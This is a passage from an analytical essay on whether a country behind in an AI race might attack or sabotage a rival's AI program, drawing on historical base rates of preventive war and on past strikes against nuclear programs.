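Like MAIM, Mazarr's argument is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Under his alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. It would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to damage.

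Mazarr does not expect promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. Patell and Guest show that a public promise restrains an ambitious leader only if breaking it would hurt the leader at least as much as dominance would benefit it. Ordinary damage to a reputation is unlikely to be that severe. Spending money up front to demonstrate goodwill does not help in their model either. An ambitious leader has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, so it would spend the money too, and the laggard would learn nothing from it.

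Mazarr therefore relies mainly on resilience. He wants to disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure and to preserve the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to get away with a strike. He argues that MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace rested on each side's inability to win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make the first strike a permanent feature of the relationship. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

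Resilience would make an attack less attractive to the laggard because it would be harder to carry out and less likely to succeed. But building resilience takes time, and the laggard could see the work in progress. If data centers are exposed today but won't be next year, a government already considering a strike has a reason to bring it forward, as Israel did when its chance to destroy Osirak was closing. The leader would do better to disperse its data centers before anyone is frightened enough to attack them.

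### Doubt without confidence

Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI would lead to preventive war, although they do not rule it out. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and they expect policymakers with no experience of it to dismiss it as science fiction. A laggard might also be unable to eliminate its rival's program, since cyberattacks might not be enough. Bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash and Wildeford and Delaney, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with one over an activity that looks harmless.

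They cite past preventive wars as evidence that laggards might attack, and their doubts are reasons to think that AI might be an exception to that pattern. A reader who cites them to show that the historical record is reassuring has their use of it backwards.

Some of their reasons for doubt may last longer than others. Disbelief could disappear within months if AI systems did something alarming enough, and it may already be weakening. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that at least one head of government takes the stakes of the race seriously, whatever he thinks about superintelligence. Clark argues that if disbelief helps to keep the peace, people who advise governments could make an attack more likely by explaining how powerful AI might become.

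Fear of nuclear retaliation should last longer, because it depends on weapons that already exist, and a laggard's officials can take it seriously without holding any view about AI. It would weaken mainly if AI made those weapons ineffective, and Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this even against superintelligence. A laggard deciding whether to strike early would also face the leader's existing nuclear forces before either side knew what AI could do to those forces.

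An AI race could also lead to war indirectly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to escalate into war. They add that a covert cyberattack might leave a government unaware that its rival had already compromised its systems, so that both sides entered a war expecting to win. Historians might not classify such a war as preventive. A forecast that laggards will not attack AI programs could therefore be correct and still fail to predict a war that the race helped to cause.

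### Adding history to the case for restraint

Delaney comes closest to arguing explicitly from past frequency, pointing out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. This record differs in scope from the claim that preventive war is rare, because it covers major wars of every motive, but only between states with nuclear weapons, and so only since 1949.

The rarity of preventive war can still add to the case for restraint, but an analyst who uses it risks double counting. States may have rarely attacked because attacks usually brought heavy losses and were uncertain to work. If so, the low base rate partly reflects the same drawbacks that Burdette, Mazarr and the others describe. Someone who has already lowered an estimate because of nuclear retaliation should not lower it again by the full amount because preventive war is rare. The record is most useful for checking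 what these arguments assume about governments, especially that frightened officials will weigh the consequences of an attack before ordering one.

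## How often preventive war has happened

Nobody has counted how often a state that expected to lose a great deal of power went to war to prevent the loss. Scholars have counted related things, and their estimates range from no wars to about a third of all wars. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and what they divided it by, so a figure without its denominator is of little use for predicting what a state that is behind in AI would do.

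### Counting wars by motive

In *The Past and Future of War* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow examined 94 wars between 1648 and 2008, using the same data as the book *Why Nations Fight*. Each war killed at least 1,000 people and involved at least one great or rising power. Lebow used histories of the period to decide who started each war and why. Standing, meaning a state's rank among other states, was a motive in 62 of the wars, while security was a motive in 19, or about one in five.

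Those 19 wars were not all preventive, so the number is best read as an upper limit. Lebow's security category covers any war to preserve a state's territory, independence or regime, as well as preemption and attacks on third countries that seemed necessary for winning a larger war. It includes the Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939. Lebow also leaned towards security in doubtful cases. For the war that began in 1914, he gave security and standing equal weight as motives, although he believed standing mattered more.

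In a later summary, *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security* (2013), Lebow adds that none of the 19 wars was associated with a power transition, in which a rising state overtakes the leading one. The same data can therefore give a figure of 20 percent or zero, depending on whether all 19 wars are counted or only those associated with a power transition.

The count of zero results partly from Lebow's definitions. He calls a state "rising" if it is seeking recognition as a great power, whether or not its strength is growing. He classes Russia as an established great power from 1721 to 1917, so even if Germany went to war in 1914 partly because the Russian army was growing, the war cannot appear in his data as an attack on a rising power.

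Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reached a higher figure with a more mechanical method. The study covers the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and uses databases that label some states "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the status quo. When a state without that label attacked one with it, Lindley assumes that the attacker acted out of fear. Fifteen wars fit this description, and another 11 are ambiguous, mostly because both sides were revisionist. Preemptive and preventive wars therefore make up 19 percent of the total if none of the ambiguous wars count and 33 percent if all of them do.

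Lindley's best estimate is 23 wars, or 29 percent. This includes 15 clear cases, in which the attacker had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined power. Revisionists that attacked contented states averaged 70 percent. The attackers in the 11 ambiguous wars were mostly closer to 45 percent, so Lindley counts eight of those wars as well. This assumes that weaker attackers acted out of fear, which is plausible but unproven. The method also produces some odd results, such as classifying the Vietnam War as preemptive or preventive because the databases list North Vietnam as revisionist and the United States as the initiator.

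Lindley cannot separate preemption from prevention because the databases do not record how imminent a threat was. The political scientist Dan Reiter did count preemptive wars separately, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen* (1995), and found only three since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. His count does not show that preventive wars are also rare, and a laggard in AI would usually be acting preventively. Removing all three of Reiter's wars from Lindley's 23 would still leave 20, or 25 percent of the total.

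### Fear of decline and the largest wars

Copeland's *The Origins of Major War*, which Rendall and colleagues cite, nearly reverses Lebow's conclusion. In Copeland's theory, the state most likely to start a major war is one that has the strongest armed forces but expects to decline, especially if it sees the decline as deep and inevitable. A rising state has no good reason to attack, since it could win more easily by waiting. Copeland says that a declining great power brought on all nine major wars he considers, which are the two world wars and seven wars before 1900. In his account, German leaders held off from starting both world wars until they saw Germany declining.

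Lebow also identifies nine wars that drew in most of the great powers, but explains them differently. In six of them, the state that started the fighting wanted a short war against a weaker opponent and misjudged who else would join in. The two explanations are sometimes compatible. In 1914 Austria-Hungary wanted a local war with Serbia, and fear of Russia's growth could still have made Germany more willing to back it. The two accounts of the Second World War in Europe are harder to reconcile. Lebow classes Hitler's wars as "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation, while Copeland connects the outbreak of the war with the rise of Russia.

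Reclassifying a few wars would raise Lebow's 19 only slightly. The bigger difference is that Copeland starts from major wars and looks back for their cause. His nine out of nine is therefore the proportion of major wars that a declining power brought on, not the proportion of declining powers that started one. If great powers faced 18 deep declines over the same period, half ended in such a war, but if they faced 180, only 5 percent did. Copeland's theory could be right in either case, so it doesn't give a base rate by itself.

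### Whether a rival's growth makes war likelier

To avoid this problem, some researchers compare periods that ended in war with periods that did not. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) observed that nobody had yet done this for the preventive motive in general, and found that the motive was often present when states went to war but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

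Those two findings can both be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that one rival was gaining on the other in 60 percent of the years before wars and also in 60 percent of peaceful years. A historian who studied only the wars would find that one side had been declining before most of them, although decline made war no more likely. If Lemke is right, part of the case that Copeland and others have built from individual wars may have this weakness.

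But Lemke may have missed the shifts that frighten governments most. Levy criticizes the study for measuring power with a single aggregate index and recommends separate military, economic and demographic measures. Even those would miss many sudden gains in power. The standard databases, which Lindley also uses, combine population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. None of these would have shown how much the trans-Siberian railway was about to help Russia in East Asia. They would not show a breakthrough in AI algorithms either, so a null result based on them is weak evidence about AI.

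A second difficulty is that a declining state fears its rival's future power, but most data measure current power. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, therefore built a statistical model of future power to stand in for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it. Their measure is closer to the theory than Lemke's, so their result deserves more weight on whether fear of decline contributes to war at all.

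It still does not show that such wars are common, because a real effect can leave the probability low. A risk of one in a thousand is still small after it triples. A statistical forecast also does not measure what a particular government believed. Leaders of a lagging state might be far more or far less alarmed by AI than any forecast from past data would suggest.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) extends Lemke's work to pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and finds that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely. This fits the commitment problem, because a rising state that can borrow cheaply can pay its rival more today, out of future income, and so has a better chance of avoiding war. The paper's model also implies that improbable but extreme power shifts are the most dangerous. That would include an AI race in which a decisive strategic advantage is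 possible but far from certain. However, the paper's historical evidence covers only the effect of interest rates, so its result about extreme shifts remains theoretical.

### What to divide by

The rate depends much more on the choice of denominator than on most disputes about individual wars. The table shows the counts above divided by several denominators.

| Wars counted | Denominator | Rate |
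|---|---|---|
| Lindley's 23 preemptive or preventive wars | 79 major wars | 29% of wars |
| Lebow's 19 security wars | 94 wars | 20% of wars |
| Lebow's 19 security wars | About 2,650 state-years | 0.7% per state per year |
| Lebow's 19 security wars | Roughly 9,000 pair-years | 0.2% per pair per year |

A state-year is one year of one state's existence. Lebow's state-year totals for great, dominant, rising and declining powers imply that there were seven or eight such powers at any one time. That makes about 25 pairs, or about 9,000 pair-years over 360 years. Dividing the 19 wars by this number gives a rough rate that is probably too high, because some of the wars were against states outside this group, such as Finland.

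The first two rates measure the share of wars in which fear played a part, so they depend heavily on how many wars states fought for other reasons. If half of the other 56 wars on Lindley's list had never happened, the preemptive and preventive share would have been 45 percent instead of 29, even though states would have attacked out of fear just as often. Lindley finds that on the strictest count this share doubled, from 15 percent of wars between 1816 and 1900 to 30 percent between 1946 and 1997. States may have become more willing to attack out of fear, but the same change would appear if wars of conquest had become less common.

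Dividing by pair-years gives the chance that two particular powers will fight a preventive war in a given year. At 0.2 percent a year, the chance over a ten-year AI race would be about 2 percent. This figure gives the strongest support to the claim that preventive war is rare, but most of the pair-years behind it involved no serious threat. Spain and Japan in 1880 count as much as Germany and Russia in 1914. Adding the rest of the world would lower the rate further, because about 190 states form some 18,000 pairs, and the total would then include every peaceful year between countries such as Bolivia and Nepal.

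Only the third kind of denominator, the number of large power shifts that a state expected, fits the AI question, which is about a laggard that already expects to lose a great deal. None of these studies lists such shifts. Compiling a list would require evidence of what governments expected, including governments that did nothing and so attracted less attention from historians.

Levy's short article gives some idea of how different the rate could be when counted per shift in power. It mentions 11 large shifts that frightened a rival or might have done, not counting Iran, whose case was unresolved when Levy wrote. Five of the 11 (45 percent) preceded a war, including those of 1904, 1914 and 1941. One preceded only an air strike, by Israel on Syria in 2007. No attack followed the other five, which include the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs. Levy chose these cases as illustrations, and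 shifts that ended in war are easier to remember, so the true rate is probably lower. Still, war could follow tens of percent of frightening shifts even if the annual rate for each pair of powers is a fraction of a percent.

The rate may also depend on the declining state's type of government. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller 1992) argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy has ever started one. Levy thinks "never" is too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained. If they are, a rate calculated across all declining states is too low for China if it is the one behind in AI, and too high for the United States if it is.

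The number of great powers could matter too. Copeland argues that when there are several, a declining state will start a major war only if it has a clear military advantage, because the others may join the war against it or gain from its exhaustion. When there are only two, he argues, the declining state may attack even if it is roughly equal to its rival or weaker. The European data mostly come from periods with several great powers, so on this theory they could understate the danger in a race between the United States and China. But Copeland's examples of wars between two leading powers, which are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, all predate nuclear weapons. The Cold War, the only such rivalry between nuclear powers, produced dangerous crises but no direct war between the superpowers.

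The rate has also varied over time. Security was a motive in ten of the 31 twentieth-century wars on Lebow's list but in only nine of the other 63. In the 2013 summary, Lebow says these wars cluster around attempts by a powerful state to dominate the others. A long-run average therefore combines many quiet decades with a few violent ones. If other governments saw an AI program as an attempt at domination, the violent periods would be the better comparison.

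### Attacks that fear of attack prevents

Even a complete list of large power shifts would leave out those that states were too afraid to attempt. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain how this fear could keep war rare. They argue that most large and rapid shifts result from military investments, which a government can choose not to make, whereas theories of preventive war often treat shifts as something that happens to states, as when one economy outgrows another. If a rival can clearly see whether the government is investing, and would attack if it did, the government does not invest and peace continues.

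A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A government is considering a weapons program that would be worth 10 to it if completed. The program costs 1, and an attack by its rival would cost the government 10 and end the program. The rival attacks if it detects the program, which it does with probability s. Building is then worth

10(1 − s) − 10s − 1 = 9 − 20s

to the government. This is negative if s is above 0.45, so a government that expects its rival to have a better than 45 percent chance of finding the program will not start it. There is no power shift and no war. A historian could search a century of such rivalries without finding a single preventive attack, even though the rival would have attacked every program it found.

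If detection is less likely than that, the government may hope to finish the program in secret, before its rival can stop it. But the rival knows this, so a lack of evidence no longer reassures it. The rival would always attack a government that was certain to build, so that government would do better to stop. But if the government never built, its rival would have no reason to attack, and the government would be tempted to start. In equilibrium, the government therefore builds some of the time, and its rival sometimes attacks without having seen evidence of a program.

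Many of those attacks will be mistakes. As in Patell and Guest's model, the rival is willing to attack when the chance that a hidden program exists reaches c/V, the cost of an attack divided by the loss it would prevent. The government builds just often enough to keep its rival at that threshold. If c/V is again one fifth, four in five of the attacks made without evidence hit a state that has no program. If better weapons halve the cost, nine in ten do. The same reasoning explains why *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, which makes another version of the argument, finds that states are more likely to launch preventive wars against countries that are not militarizing when such wars are more effective. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a war to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the invaders found no active nuclear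 weapons program.

An AI race fits parts of this model well. States choose whether to build a frontier AI program, and rivals can see its data centers more easily than its algorithms. AI therefore falls somewhere between the transparent case, in which deterrence prevents war, and the hidden case, in which a rival might attack on suspicion.

But AI differs from a weapons program in that companies also build it to make money. Suppose that the program in the example earns 3 in commercial profit, whether or not a rival attacks, instead of costing 1. Building is then worth 13 − 20s, and the threat of attack deters it only if the chance of detection is above 65 percent. An AI leader may therefore keep going where a government would have abandoned a secret weapons project. Companies might also give little thought to the danger of war, because other people would suffer much of the harm.

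American companies are already building AI openly. In the model, a well-informed leader does this only if it does not expect a rival to attack, perhaps because it thinks rivals fear retaliation or do not yet believe AI will shift the balance of power very much. The lack of attacks so far is therefore weak evidence about how a laggard would behave once it expected a large shift.

The same reasoning applies to the rate per large power shift. Some past leaders may have gone ahead openly because they judged their rivals unlikely to attack, while those in more danger held back. The observed rate would then understate how often rivals would have attacked if every state had gone ahead. An AI leader that weighed the danger as carefully could still use the observed rate, because it too would go ahead only when an attack seemed unlikely. The rate would be too low for companies or governments that would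 go ahead regardless of the danger.

### Telling the explanations apart

People who expect states to show restraint and people who expect them to attack can both explain why preventive war is rare. The first group can argue that declining states considered war and decided it was not worth fighting. The second can argue that rising states avoided the moves that would have provoked an attack. Because preventive war would be rare under either explanation, its rarity gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

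Other explanations favor neither side. Monteiro and Debs emphasize that large, rapid economic shifts are rare. Another explanation is uncertainty. In the model in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states cannot foresee how power will shift, so they estimate it from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models that assume states can foresee the shift. If this kind of uncertainty has prevented wars, an AI race might stay peaceful while progress is hard to interpret and become more dangerous after an unmistakable breakthrough.

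The archives of rising states could help distinguish between these explanations. If deterrence is the main reason preventive war is rare, they should contain evidence of leaders who delayed, shrank or abandoned programs for fear of attack. Levy notes that most historical studies of preventive war concentrate on the state that attacked and neglect its rising rival. In one of Levy's examples, German leaders before the First World War feared that Britain would strike their fleet, as it had struck Denmark's at Copenhagen in 1807. Germany kept building warships anyway, which suggests that fear of a preventive attack does not always stop a rising state.

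Another test is to examine power shifts that nobody chose. A government cannot easily stop its population from growing and has little wish to stop economic growth, so the threat of attack should prevent few of these shifts. If declining states rarely attacked in such cases, that would support the argument for restraint. A well-known example, which Levy mentions, is Britain's acceptance of American growth in the late nineteenth century. But that growth took decades, so the example may show only that declining states tolerate slow change.

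The most informative cases for the AI question are those in which a rising state risked attack by starting a program and its rival found out before the program was complete. The threat of attack had failed to deter the program, and the rival had to choose between using force and accepting the result. If rivals usually attacked, then preventive war is rare in large part because the threat of attack deters states from starting such programs. If rivals usually accepted the program, even when they had the means to destroy it, there would be much stronger evidence that states are reluctant to attack. Most known cases involve nuclear weapons programs.

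## Attacks on nuclear programs as a closer comparison

A government that discovers a rival's nuclear weapons program faces much the same choice as a state that is falling behind in AI. It can see that a particular technology is coming and estimate when its position will get much worse. It can also attack the program itself, with sabotage or airstrikes, without defeating the rival's armed forces. A state can do neither when a rival's economy slowly outgrows its own.

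Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian as well as military uses. A reactor can produce electricity or plutonium for bombs, and a data center can serve paying customers or be used for military research. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, supplied by France and under international safeguards. Israel bombed it anyway because Israeli leaders did not believe Iraq would keep it civilian. Chinese leaders might be just as distrustful of an American AI company's commercial purpose.

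The comparison has two large flaws. The nuclear record may understate the danger to an AI leader, because a new nuclear power usually gains protection from its enemies rather than control over them, so its rivals have less to fear than they would from a decisive strategic advantage. But nearly every state whose nuclear sites came under attack was weaker than its attacker and had no nuclear weapons, whereas the most likely AI leaders, the United States and China, both have them, so the record may also overstate the danger.

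### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration includes a leader's approval of a strike that never took place, or a request for another country's help with one. Three things made a state more likely to attack or consider attacking: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly authoritarian government in the target state, and foreign policy interests that differed from the target's.

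The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, nearly three times its standard error, and a later team got the same figure when it reran Fuhrmann and Kreps' code on their data. The matching result rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't show that the list of cases is complete. Governments rarely publish plans they dropped, so the list probably leaves out some states that considered attacking but did not.

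It is easier to predict that a government will discuss an attack than that it will order one. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explained that governments tend to discuss attacking the nuclear programs of authoritarian states, but that an actual attack typically also requires a history of violent conflict. Most attacks took place during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

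They therefore thought a strike on Iran less likely than news coverage implied. Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States, and it had spread its program over many sites, some of them perhaps secret. In 2025, both countries bombed Iran. This suggests that dispersed facilities and the lack of a past war give limited protection over a decade or more, although Israel and Iran had by then been attacking each other for years. The bombing does not refute the forecast, which concerned the 2012 crisis and allowed that an attack might come.

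The United States and China meet some of these conditions. Their troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, though not since, and their interests diverge. The effect of regime type depends on which of them leads in AI. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, notes that the states without nuclear weapons that were struck were all undemocratic, although several democracies built the bomb or considered building it. If this pattern holds for AI, an American program is in less danger of attack than a Chinese one would be.

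One finding supports those who expect states that are behind in AI to attack. An earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), reports that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. States accepted substantial consequences if they thought a rival's bomb would seriously threaten them.

In individual cases, however, the likely consequences do seem to have deterred attacks. According to Fuhrmann, the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean sites partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. India dropped a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly for fear of condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected severe political damage, although he thought the mission would be easy. Leaders may give such consequences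 less weight when a threat seems mortal than when it is merely worrying. In that case, a state behind in AI that feared for its survival would accept severe consequences to stop its rival. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so none of the attackers risked nuclear retaliation from the state they attacked.

### Attacks and restraint since 1949

Fuhrmann's survey describes more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites since 1941, most of them in wartime. It also describes nine programs that a rival seriously considered attacking outside an existing war, before the target had nuclear weapons. These belonged to China, Israel, South Africa, Iraq, Pakistan, India, North Korea, Syria and Iran. Rivals have attacked three of the nine: Iraq's, Syria's and, since Fuhrmann wrote, Iran's.

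One in three is far higher than any rate per pair of states per year, but it is the chance of an attack only once a rival has seriously considered one. The rate per nuclear program would be lower, because for many programs, such as those of Britain and France, there is no evidence that a rival considered an attack.

Israel took part in all three attacks. The six programs that were not attacked had other rivals: the United States, the Soviet Union, Egypt, India, Pakistan and South Korea. Without Israel, the peacetime record would contain no attacks until 2025, when the United States joined in bombing Iran. So the rate of one in three may mostly reflect the policy of one small country that believed a hostile neighbor's bomb could destroy it. Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid, said that without it "this country and this people would have been lost".

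Those who expect attacks on AI programs can argue that this makes Israel the best guide, since a laggard facing a rival's decisive strategic advantage would share its fear. But Israel also had air superiority, and its targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its record shows what a frightened state does when it can attack fairly safely, which a laggard could not do against a nuclear-armed AI leader.

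The table sets the main attacks beside the two cases in which a superpower considered attacking China and did not.

| Case | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Means used | Effect on the program | Did war follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | No | Airstrike | Destroyed the main reactor; overall delay disputed | No |
| Israel against Syria, 2007 | No | Airstrike | Wrecked the reactor before it operated | No |
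| Stuxnet against Iran, discovered in 2010 | No | Malware | Destroyed centrifuges; temporary disruption | No |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, June 2025 | No | Air campaign and killing of scientists | Destroyed or badly damaged most enrichment plants | 12 days of fighting, then a longer war from February 2026 |
| United States towards China, 1963–64 | No | None | None; China tested a bomb in 1964 | No |
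| Soviet Union towards China, 1969 | Yes | None | None | Border fighting, but no wider war |

Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows how hard it is to measure how long an attack delays a nuclear program. The raid destroyed the center of Iraq's program and killed 11 people, and Fuhrmann and Kreps note that France afterwards refused to help the program. But Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that the attack triggered a weapons program where none had existed, which would mean that it gave Iraq a stronger reason to want a bomb.

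Iran is the most important recent case. Twelve days of bombing in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, still had not been able to visit that plant in November 2026. The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. President Trump named stopping an Iranian bomb as one of the major reasons, although he had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the program, according to *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (Associated Press, 2026).

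This war belongs in any count of recent preventive wars, even if Trump had other motives. It also shows the difficulty that Leventoğlu and Slantchev raised about the theory, because the first attack did not settle the dispute and one of the attackers was fighting again over the same program within nine months. In October 2026, the IAEA's head said the agency had seen no repairs at the damaged sites. That is a delay of at least 16 months, although inspectors had no access to the bombed facilities.

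The two decisions not to attack China's nuclear program matter more for AI than their number suggests, because they are the only ones in which one major power considered attacking another's program. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed options ranging from sabotage to nuclear strikes. The United States held back even though China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. But the United States already had a huge nuclear arsenal and did not expect a Chinese bomb to let China control it. Its restraint shows that a superpower may tolerate a large and unwelcome change in a rival's strength, but not that it would tolerate its own defeat.

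By 1969 China had been a nuclear power for five years. Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on the border, and Fuhrmann says that Moscow seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities. China's few nuclear weapons may have been the decisive reason Moscow held back, but the prospect of a long land war against the world's most populous country would have been discouraging enough on its own.

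Several other decisions were close. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. William Perry, the American defense secretary in 1994, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop" North Korea's program. That crisis ended for a time with a deal, the Agreed Framework. If only India's decision had gone the other way, the rate would be four in nine instead of three in nine.

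These cases partly explain why preventive war is rare. Threats of attack did not deter these nine governments from starting nuclear programs, and most of their rivals then chose not to use force. This supports the view that states are reluctant to attack. The exception is a state that thought its existence was at stake and had a good chance of success.

### Adding covert sabotage

The number of attacks is much higher if sabotage counts as an attack. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists 70 known operations against nuclear programs between 1940 and 2023, several times the number in Fuhrmann's survey. The list includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks as well as strikes. Assassination was the most common method, followed by airstrikes. Fifteen of the operations took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s.

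Some of the incidents Horschig describes are hard to call attacks. In 2021 North Korean hackers broke into South Korea's nuclear research institute, and in 2022 a Russian group targeted three American national laboratories. Nobody has established whether the group meant to disrupt weapons work or only to spy on it. A stricter definition of an attack would lower the total, and leaving out operations attributed to Israel would lower it further, although eight other states have also carried out such operations.

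More operations do not mean that proportionately more programs were attacked, because the total of 70 counts each of the repeated attacks by Israel and others on Iran's program. The main change to the list of nine programs is that North Korea's now counts as attacked, since the United States has allegedly sabotaged its missile tests. This raises the share of programs that suffered some kind of attack from three in nine to four in nine.

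| What counts as an attack | Count |
|---|---|
| Peacetime airstrikes by 2012, in Fuhrmann and Kreps | 2 |
| Attacks on nuclear sites since 1941, including wartime, in Fuhrmann | More than 12 |
| All known operations by 2023, in Horschig | 70 |
| Programs attacked openly, of the nine that rivals considered attacking | 3 of 9 |
| The same nine, with covert sabotage included | 4 of 9 |

The count of programs is the better guide to whether a state will start sabotaging a rival. The count of operations suggests that a state that starts will probably do so repeatedly, so the first clear act of sabotage by a state that is behind in AI would be a strong sign of more to come.

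Sabotage has had fairly mild political consequences. In the dataset summary for *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye*, Horschig (2024) finds that other governments have mostly only condemned it verbally, and that their response depends on whether the target speaks up. But covert operations achieve less. They may delay a program without stopping it, and Horschig thinks Stuxnet made Iran push its nuclear program harder.

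Covert campaigns also sometimes become open. According to a Georgia Tech analysis, states had historically killed nuclear scientists in secret, but in June 2025 Israel openly targeted several in Iran while also bombing facilities there. Years of sabotage had preceded that air campaign. A forecast that treats sabotage as a safe substitute for war should allow for the possibility that sabotage is an early stage of war.

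### A target that can retaliate

Sobek, Foster and Robison find that the closer a state gets to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater the risk that another state will attack it. Once it has them, the risk drops sharply, though not below the level for states that never sought them. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so an AI program in either country would have that protection from the start.

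Fuhrmann's survey contains no peacetime attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered striking China, and Libya hoped to hit Israel's reactor after the Osirak raid but could not find partners. Iraq fired missiles towards the Israeli reactor during the 1991 war, but they missed. The alleged American sabotage of North Korean missile tests is the clearest sign that nuclear weapons do not rule out covert action, although in that case a superpower was acting against a much weaker state.

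Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat in defending MAIM. They observe that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They take this as proof that a vague threat can deter.

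It is good evidence for that general claim, but it weakens their prediction about sabotage, because the threat in their example protects the United States from saboteurs. If fear of American retaliation has helped keep rivals from shutting down the power grid, it should also make them hesitate to shut down the country's most valuable data centers. A defender of the prediction could fairly reply that no rival has yet had a pressing reason to attack the grid, but that a rival would have a pressing reason to stop superintelligence. So the grid's safety is only modest evidence that data centers would be safe if the state behind in the race were frightened.

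### Whether force could stop an AI program

Israel needed to destroy only one facility in Iraq and one in Syria. Iran had several, and in 1991 the United States failed to bomb parts of Iraq's program because it did not know they existed. An AI program could be even harder to stop. Wildeford and Delaney argue that its owners could rebuild destroyed data centers, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MAIM's defenders answer that today's largest data centers are too big to hide easily. Both sides could be right at different times. Barnett and Scher think that AI programs are probably highly visible and vulnerable to sabotage while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

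Attackers of nuclear programs usually faced a single national effort, whereas several private American companies are pursuing the same goal in AI. As a made-up example, suppose the leading American company is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one. If China destroyed the leading company's entire program, the second company would take the lead, so the United States would lose only three months and China would still be six months behind. To catch up, China would have to disable every American company ahead of it, or something they all depended on.

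An American attack on a Chinese program would face the same problem if China had several strong companies. A government that merged its companies into one national project would lose this protection, because a single attack could then set back all of the country's AI development. People who favor such a project for its security against theft should weigh that benefit against this risk.

Software is also easier to save than machinery. A model is a file, and copies in other buildings would survive the destruction of the data center that trained it. Iran offers a rough parallel, since its enriched uranium may have outlasted the plants that produced it. In August 2026, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* cited experts who thought Iran might still hold enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. But a saved model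 needs a great many chips to do substantial research, much as enriched uranium needs further work to become a weapon. Destroying computing capacity could therefore delay the leader even if every file survived.

Copying also gives the trailing state an alternative to attack that nuclear rivals did not have. A state that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas a stolen model works on any suitable hardware. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. In a comment on their essay, a defender of MAIM replied that theft is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That definition makes MAIM more likely to come true only because it counts ordinary espionage as an attack, even though theft does not damage the leader's program.

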